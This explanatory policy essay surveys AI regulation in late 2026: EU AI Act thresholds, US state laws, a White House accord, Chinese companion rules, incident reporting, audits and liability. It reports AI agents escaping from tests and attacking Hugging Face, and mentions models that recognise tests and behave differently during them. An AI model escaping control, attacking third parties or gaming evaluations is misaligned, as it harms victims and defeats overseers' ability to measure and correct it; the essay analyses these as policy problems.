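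The attack on Hugging Face gave the Commission an early test of its new powers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. In early November, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the European Commission still lacked an overall picture. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she also said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

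In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

The Act may not cover the agents' attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act excludes models a company uses for research or development before placing them on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches, while Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

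A power to withdraw a model from the market is useless if the model was never put on the market, which is a serious gap for anyone worried about future systems. A company that built broadly superhuman AI might not sell it for years, because it could earn more by using the system to design drugs or better AI. California's law on advanced models goes a little further by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

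### American states and Congress

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks and protects employees who report dangers. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026) describes New York's equivalent, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws are threshold rules, as are a failed Utah bill and a bill before Congress.

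| Law or bill | Position in December 2026 | Computation used in training | Developer's annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable | Over 10²⁵ operations | No minimum |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | In effect | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million for the heaviest duties |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million |
| Utah's HB 286 | Failed | Over 10²⁶ | At least $500 million for the heaviest duties |
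| FRONTIER Act | Before Congress | Over 10²⁶ | |

Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the Utah bill, written by a Republican, passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which later died in the state Senate.

The Trump administration has spent a year trying to override state AI laws by executive order and other means short of legislation. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states by statute from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan now wants stricter state laws to survive.

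Trahan's new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Of the rules covered here, this one most directly addresses how superhuman AI might arrive, though developers would not need permission for such work. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to hold hearings and pass bills in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, and neither majority could override a presidential veto.

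States have also written rules on present uses. California bans firing decisions that AI makes alone, a rule that would still make sense if the software never misjudged a worker. Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI in important decisions, but replaced it in May 2026 with one based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

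Colorado and the EU both retreated from duties to test software that many firms use in important decisions. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that such duties are politically fragile because so many firms have to pay for them.

### A voluntary accord and China's companion rules

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is about future systems, as its name indicates, but nobody can enforce it in court. It is also based on the assumption that the companies will continue developing AI.

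China's rules on AI services that imitate human companions, in effect since 15 July 2026, concern a present use. That month, the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* that two of the country's largest technology companies were withdrawing such agents. A December 2025 draft from China's internet regulator would have barred companies from designing these services to replace social contact or make users dependent, and required them to remind users to take a break after two hours.

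That draft's ban on fostering dependence is unusual because it addresses a harm that, like the harm from endless scrolling, grows as the product improves. A rule like this could remain useful for much more capable companions, although it sets no threshold and doesn't mention future systems.

### Preparing without a date

Threshold rules suit legislators who can't tell when a powerful system will arrive. A highway authority can post a weight limit on a bridge without forecasting when heavier lorries will come into use. Similarly, a law that applies above a given level of computation or capability takes effect for each developer when it reaches that level, whether that is next year or in 2050. If progress stalls, few new developers have to comply and the rule imposes little burden.

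But somebody has to choose what to measure and what level to set. The law also depends on someone measuring honestly, and developers know the most about their own models.

### How the EU's threshold works and ages

The EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The law presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also add a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

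For most language models, a standard approximation gives the computation:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that it trains on. The first two models in the table are invented, and the third is one that Meta released in 2024.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Over the threshold? |
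|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | No |
| B | 100 billion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

Users would find models A and B almost impossible to tell apart, yet only B's developer has the extra duties. Every numerical limit, including a speed limit, has this fault, which is tolerable if the limit is roughly in the right place. Meta's model is over the EU's limit but well under the American limit of 10²⁶ operations.

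Keeping the limit in the right place is harder. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, traces the EU's figure to the technology of 2023. Better training methods have since reduced the computation needed for a given level of performance. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it halves about every eight months. At that rate, the computation needed to match a 10²⁵ model from 2023 falls after *t* months to

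$$C(t) = 10^{25} \times 2^{-t/8}$$

which is about 4.4 × 10²³ after three years, less than a twentieth of the threshold. Epoch AI's range was wide. If the halving takes 14 months instead, the figure is about a sixth of the threshold. Either way, a developer in 2026 could match the models that worried legislators in 2023 and stay well below the line.

At the same time, more and more models exceed the threshold, because companies are also spending more on computation. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass it within months. So the threshold now excludes some models as capable as the best of 2023 and includes some that are not among the best of today.

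The Commission leans towards covering the most capable models at any given time. It explains that the models covered by the Act may change as the technology advances and society adapts. This makes sense for dangers that nobody has seen before, which are most likely to appear first in the newest models, but less sense for biological weapons. A model that could help someone make one in 2026 will be just as helpful in 2028, even if better models exist by then, unless governments have improved their defences.

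According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany wanted a higher limit for a different reason, which was to spare their own companies the burden. Experts including Bengio also supported revising the limit and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption.

The Act requires the Commission to change the figure when necessary, which it can do without new legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among that year's priorities, but the Act still had 10²⁵ at the end of July. A power to update a rule does little good if the regulator is slow to use it, though the Commission may reasonably fear that frequent changes would make it hard for companies to plan.

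### Tests and self-assessment

A law could use direct measures of capability instead. These would also reflect changes made after training, which training computation does not. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply with different software around it, a difference that would not appear in a count of training operations.

Once the best models get nearly everything on a test right, the test can still show that a model has passed some minimum, but not how far beyond it the model is. A law with stricter duties at each higher level of capability would therefore need new tests every year or so. Models that recognise tests and behave differently during them are a worse problem, since a regulator may not find out that the score was wrong.

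Developers do most of the measuring, whichever measure the law uses. Several European organisations, with researchers including Russell, objected to this in an open letter in November 2026. They argued that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify figures such as the computation used, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which the Future of Life Institute publishes. The EU has few people to do this. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives the size of the unit that evaluates models.

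A revenue threshold is easier to check, because companies already file accounts, and it exempts start-ups from the strictest duties. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. As training gets cheaper, a small company could build a model that warrants those duties and still earn too little to be covered.

### The case for waiting

Critics of early regulation can point to the EU's AI Act. The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, contained no rules for general-purpose models. It sorted AI by use, which seemed natural when most systems did one thing. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models. They also made the duties for high-risk systems depend on standards that weren't finished, and had to postpone those duties. Critics could argue that if well-staffed institutions can misjudge the near future this badly, they should not write rules for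 systems that don't exist yet.

Mistaken rules can also become permanent, because companies that have paid to comply with them may defend them to keep out new competitors, and officials build careers on them. Conflicting rules add further costs. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, mentions laws that require age checks while restricting the personal data a company could use for them. He thinks such burdens fall hardest on small firms.

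People also lose benefits when a rule delays a product. The CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Some $561 billion of this is tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the association expects. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the association's own assumption about how much state laws slow adoption, so it doesn't measure the benefits people actually lose.

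The EU's record also suggests that embarrassing mistakes in a law need not become permanent. Legislators added the missing chapter before the Act passed, and they postponed the unworkable duties before those duties took effect. The computing threshold is a better example of entrenchment, since it remains in place even though nobody seems to defend the figure.

Poor information is a good reason to avoid detailed technical requirements, but not to avoid requiring companies to report. A government that doesn't know how often AI agents escape from tests can't find out by waiting for companies to volunteer the information. The absence of a rule can also become entrenched, as Collingridge's dilemma implies, because businesses come to depend on it.

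Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, made a similar point about a proposal to freeze state AI laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. If the length of tasks that models can do reliably keeps doubling every 4.2 months, it will grow about 380-fold in three years. His remark is an argument against a freeze, but it applies equally to any state law that describes today's technology in detail.

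The case for waiting is therefore strongest against rules that specify how a future system must work, fairly strong against fixed numbers with no review date, and weak against a duty to tell the government what has already gone wrong.

### Incident reports

Reporting duties help with both present and future systems because incidents can occur at any level of capability. Officials can use reports of biased hiring software to decide which firms to inspect, and reports of escaped AI agents to decide whether the next model needs stronger controls.

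Most current reporting duties don't cover both the harms of today's AI and the risks of future systems. California gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and New York will allow 72 hours. Neither law would require an employer to report that its software had rejected qualified women. To cover both, a legislature would have to extend the duty to firms that use AI in important decisions, perhaps only where a court or an audit had found discrimination, so that officials didn't receive more reports than they could handle.

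The developer may also learn of an incident after the victim does. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably behind it, so a reporting duty that applied only to OpenAI would have produced no report in those four days, however short the deadline. Victims also need somewhere to report, and developers need a duty to monitor their agents so that they notice the incidents they must report.

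### Audits

An outside audit is the obvious answer when developers evaluate their own systems, and people on both sides of the earlier disagreements about AI ethics and safety want one. The September 2026 accord includes an outside auditor, and Trahan's bill would require audits for some work. The Utah lawmaker, the trade association and the privacy group that debated state laws in December agreed that AI needs more oversight, though they disagreed about much else.

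Auditors need standards to audit against, though. The EU delayed its rules on hiring software because the standards weren't ready, and standards for very capable agents are likely to be harder to write. Auditors also have a reason to be lenient when the company they audit chooses and pays them, as accounting scandals have shown. A regulator could instead assign the auditors and charge the company.

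### Liability

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes. It requires no forecast or threshold, and it lets the company find the cheapest way to avoid harm, which the company probably knows better than a legislator does.

Existing liability rules have gaps. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim under it, and mainly for injury, damaged property or lost data. A rejected job applicant or a company such as Hugging Face would have to rely on other law. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Lau and colleagues report that in the United States, Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for AI liability rules, compulsory incident reports and a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

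Liability works less well as the possible harm grows, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the expected payment is only

$$0.01 \times \$100 \text{ billion} = \$1 \text{ billion}$$

so the developer bears a hundredth of the risk it creates. If the harm is human extinction, it pays nothing, since nobody is left to sue.

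As a partial solution, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when a company causes limited harm through conduct that could have caused a catastrophe. The added damages would reflect the larger risk. In the case of the attack on Hugging Face, a court would consider how much damage the agents might have done if they had been more capable or had attacked a hospital instead. Judges would have to estimate probabilities that experts dispute, and two courts might reach very different figures. But the company would pay for its risky conduct before a catastrophe happened, while it still had the money and the people it endangered could still benefit.
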